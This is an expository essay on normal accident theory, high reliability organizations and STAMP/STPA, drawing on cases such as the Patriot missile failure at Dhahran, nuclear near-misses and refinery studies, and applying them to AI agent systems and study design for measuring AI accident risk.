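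Air traffic control may not be a counterexample to Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues attribute its safety to loose coupling. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit how one sector can affect the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself thought its coupling had loosened. Its record therefore supports the advice to loosen coupling, but it also shows that an industry's accident risk depends partly on design.

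The sailor's authority to call off a landing works because the aircraft can usually circle and try again safely. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, a company can safely let any agent halt its payments only if late payments do little harm.

### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the US military had come close to disaster with its nuclear weapons, although organizations that look after such weapons should be the most likely to achieve high reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack.

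Sagan tested both theories on that crisis, the early warning system and a 1968 bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, according to *Book Reviews The Limits of Safety*. The bomber carried four nuclear bombs, and the crash contaminated the area with plutonium. The next day, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

Sagan blamed the near-accidents on the inherent limits of organizational safety, not on military incompetence. He wrote that the military had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected," in a passage that Milan (2016) quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. In a review that Sagan's publisher quotes, Perrow wrote that the book had brought the theory much closer to maturity.

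But no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues point out that the near misses Sagan documented could be evidence of luck or of strong defenses. The record is too short to tell which. Even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without one would be 55 percent.

### High reliability with AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wants organizations that use AI for high-risk work to meet the high-reliability standard, with the AI as part of the team. The AI would watch for near misses and side effects, combine several different models, and pass problems to the right person.

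He would not use AI where the people around it cannot work this way. When police in South Wales tried face recognition in 15 deployments at public events, they caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alerts were wrong. Officers at an event had time to check each alert before acting, but an officer wearing a body camera who confronts somebody possibly armed would not, though the software might make the same mistakes.

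Dietterich also suggests that the AI should monitor the team for overconfidence and complacency, and halt operations when it detects them. The AI would then have authority like that of the sailor who can stop a landing, which again is safe only if operations can be halted safely.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on high reliability organizations for ways to manage AI agents. The conditions that Leveson and colleagues identified are a serious obstacle to this approach, because nobody understands a large language model as thoroughly as an aircraft carrier's crew understands its equipment, and a company may replace a model before its staff have learned how it fails.

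### Vague concepts and circular ratings

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), argues that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts, appears to be wrong in some crucial respects and is of little use to policymakers. He also criticizes high reliability theory in *Issues in safety science*.

Perrow himself estimated that system accidents made up no more than 1 percent of the events that nuclear plants reported, which supports the criticism that few accidents fit his theory. Rare accidents can still matter if they are severe. But Perrow also concluded that Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl were not system accidents, so his theory does not explain some of the worst disasters.

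The theory's vague concepts are a bigger problem, because they make it hard to test. Perrow and Piccard could not agree on whether an assembly line is tightly coupled. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred a system's coupling and complexity from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, the match between his ratings and the accidents is unsurprising. He proposed testing the scheme on new systems, with more rigorous concepts.

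Leveson and colleagues think Perrow's ratings do not match the accident record. He put aircraft in the most dangerous corner of his grid, yet commercial flights have very few accidents, while mining, which he placed much lower, has historically been very dangerous. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing that contradict his ratings, but this is unfair because Perrow classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled.

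Accident rates are hard to compare across industries because the hazards differ. A teddy bear factory can have a complex, tightly coupled production line and still release no toxic gas. Leveson and colleagues also favor rating individual designs instead of whole industries, since engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system. Two AI agents can likewise use the same model but differ in coupling, for example if one prepares payments for a person to send the next morning and the other sends them at once.

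Some work on AI risk assumes the theory is correct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, uses it to divide risks into linear and nonlinear ones.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson and colleagues also accuse both schools of confusing reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though its parts were reliable. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, as expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early. An unforeseen interaction caused the crash, but it does not fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident because no part had failed.

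Their alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. Every controller, whether a person or a program, relies on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the process, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

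STPA, the method based on STAMP, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. Next they look for commands that would be dangerous to give, omit or mistime. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and pays again if the bank has not confirmed the first payment within five minutes. On a busy day the bank takes ten minutes, so the agent pays twice, even though the agent and the bank both work as specified. Analysts could foresee this by asking when a payment command would be dangerous. The company could then number its payments so that the bank rejects duplicates, which removes the hazard with little extra complexity. Perrow's objection to safety devices applies mainly to backups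 and alarms, which Leveson and colleagues consider among the least effective ways to make a system safe.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They wrote prompts about what can go wrong in each part of a control loop, including the controller, the sensors and delays, and tried them on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework does not yet fully address systems with several agents or no single controller, which are the most likely to produce unplanned interactions.

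A defender of Perrow could reply that the company's analysts would still have to think of the bank's delay. STPA makes their search more systematic, but they can still miss things. And after any accident, investigators can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so describing accidents as failures of control does not predict which systems will have them.

### The Patriot missile at Dhahran

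On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its 24-bit registers could not store one tenth exactly. Each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After the battery had run for 100 hours, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, and the area the radar searched for the Scud had shifted by 687 meters.

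Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing the drift, and it released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a failure. The Israeli data implied a limit of about 20 hours, but officials had not worked it out. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

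Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that this was not a normal accident, despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because people understood the cause and had a fix. Ding blames the distance between the contractor's programmers and the soldiers who used the system. He also says the Army did not prioritize the fix, whereas GAO reports that officials attributed the delay to wartime transport. Either way, telling the crew to restart the computer every few hours would probably have been enough. Tight coupling left no time once the Scud was in the air, but the crew had had four days to restart the computer.

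Ding found similar problems behind other military accidents. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that the plane was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer had pushed for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the ship's combat system did not have one. Ding accepts that Perrow's theory explains some accidents better. In 2003, Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. This flaw contributed to the shooting down of an American jet and would have been hard to discover during development.

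*Unsafe at any AUC* claims more broadly that before most disasters, people knew of the hazards and did not act on them. Barkett and colleagues note that the commission investigating Three Mile Island also blamed shortcomings in how the nuclear industry and its regulator approached safety.

Hindsight can make such warnings look clearer than they were, because people learn which of an industry's many event reports mattered only after an accident. The *Vincennes* case partly avoids this problem. A government report criticizing the testing of the ship's combat system came out three weeks after the shooting, but the interviews for the report took place before the shooting.

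### Wolf's refinery studies

Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, tested the theory statistically in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Wolf measured complexity by modeling a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where these connect and where operators control flow, pressure and temperature. He then calculated an index that represented the largest number of states the refinery could be in. This number grows quickly as parts are added. For example, ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible states, and 20 have over a million.

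In one study, refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's theory, but Sammarco points out that the study covered a narrow range of accidents and used an index that works only for refineries.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf treated a refinery's resources as a factor in its coupling and found a statistically significant relationship between resources and accidental releases (p = 0.01). The p-value does not measure how much a shortage of resources raises the risk. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the technology.

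Both results have other possible explanations. If every pipe is equally likely to leak, a refinery with 3,000 pipes will average three times as many leaks as one with 1,000, even if no failures interact. A refinery that is short of money may also spend less on maintenance, so its parts fail more often. And a count of releases can include leaks from a single corroded pipe, which Perrow would call component failure accidents. A stricter test would count only accidents in which several failures interacted unexpectedly.

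Sammarco tested part of the theory on software. He had 32 people use simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. As complexity increased, they rated the system less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. He took 15 measures of complexity from diagrams of how the system's variables depended on one another, and five of them correlated with these ratings. The experiment supports Perrow's claim that complexity confuses operators, but it did not measure accidents.

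### What a test on AI systems would need

A comparable test for AI would need many systems that do similar work, such as handling customer refunds at different companies. Researchers could measure complexity by mapping which agents, programs and people can change something another one uses, then counting the paths the designers had not planned. They could measure coupling by planting a harmless error and comparing how long it takes to become irreversible with how long staff take to stop it. They should rate every system before looking at its accident record, to avoid the circularity Perrow worried about.

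They would also need exposure data, meaning how much work each system does. A company with 20 accidents in 10 million refunds has a tenth the accident rate of one with 2 in 100,000.

The comparison group should include companies that handle refunds without AI, and AI systems with only one of Perrow's two properties or neither. Suppose systems with neither property have one accident per million refunds, and systems with either property alone have two. If systems with both have three, the two effects just add together. A rate of eight would support Perrow's view that the combination is especially dangerous.

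Serious accidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. If systems in one group had a 1 percent chance of an accident per year and systems in another had a 2 percent chance, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 systems in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If near misses are ten times as common as accidents, a study that counted near misses instead would need about 200 systems per group.

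Careful companies tend to report more near misses, so every company would have to record them automatically and in the same way for the counts to be comparable. The Army learned of the Patriot missile system's clock drift from Israeli recorders. American commanders had decided not to use recorders because they feared the devices could shut the system down.

Companies that choose tight coupling may also differ in other ways, such as being in more of a hurry. Researchers could separate the effect of coupling from the effects of these differences by randomly choosing some teams to hold each refund for an hour before paying it.

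### Inevitable eventually or likely soon

Perrow's theory implies that in some settings a major accident becomes "more rather than less probable over time," as PSNet's note on his book puts it. If each year has an independent chance p of an accident, the formula used earlier for faulty patches gives the chance of at least one accident in n years:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of an accident stays at 0.1 percent each year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 percent over 10 years, 9.5 percent over 100 years and 63 percent over 1,000 years. It approaches 100 percent over longer periods, so an accident is inevitable eventually but unlikely within anyone's lifetime.

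The same is true of any system with a constant risk above zero, including a simple, loosely coupled one. Calling an accident inevitable therefore tells us little unless we also know p. An accident may also not be inevitable if people keep making the system safer. If p starts at 0.1 percent and halves every year, the chance that an accident ever happens is about 0.2 percent.

When many systems are in use, an accident in at least one of them can be likely within a short time, even if the risk for each is low. With 1,000 independent systems, each with an annual risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one accident in the first year is 63 percent. A company that runs one of them and a regulator that oversees all of them can therefore reasonably disagree about how urgent the problem is.

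The formula does not measure how much harm an accident will do. An office system with a 50 percent annual chance of a $10,000 accident has an expected loss of $5,000 a year, while a chemical plant with a 0.01 percent annual chance of a $1 billion accident has an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

Shared components can also change the size of an accident without changing the average number of failures. If 1,000 systems each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, an average of one fails each year. If they all depend on the same AI model and fail only when it does, with the same 0.1 percent chance, the average is still one failure a year. But on average, no systems fail in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail at once in the other year.
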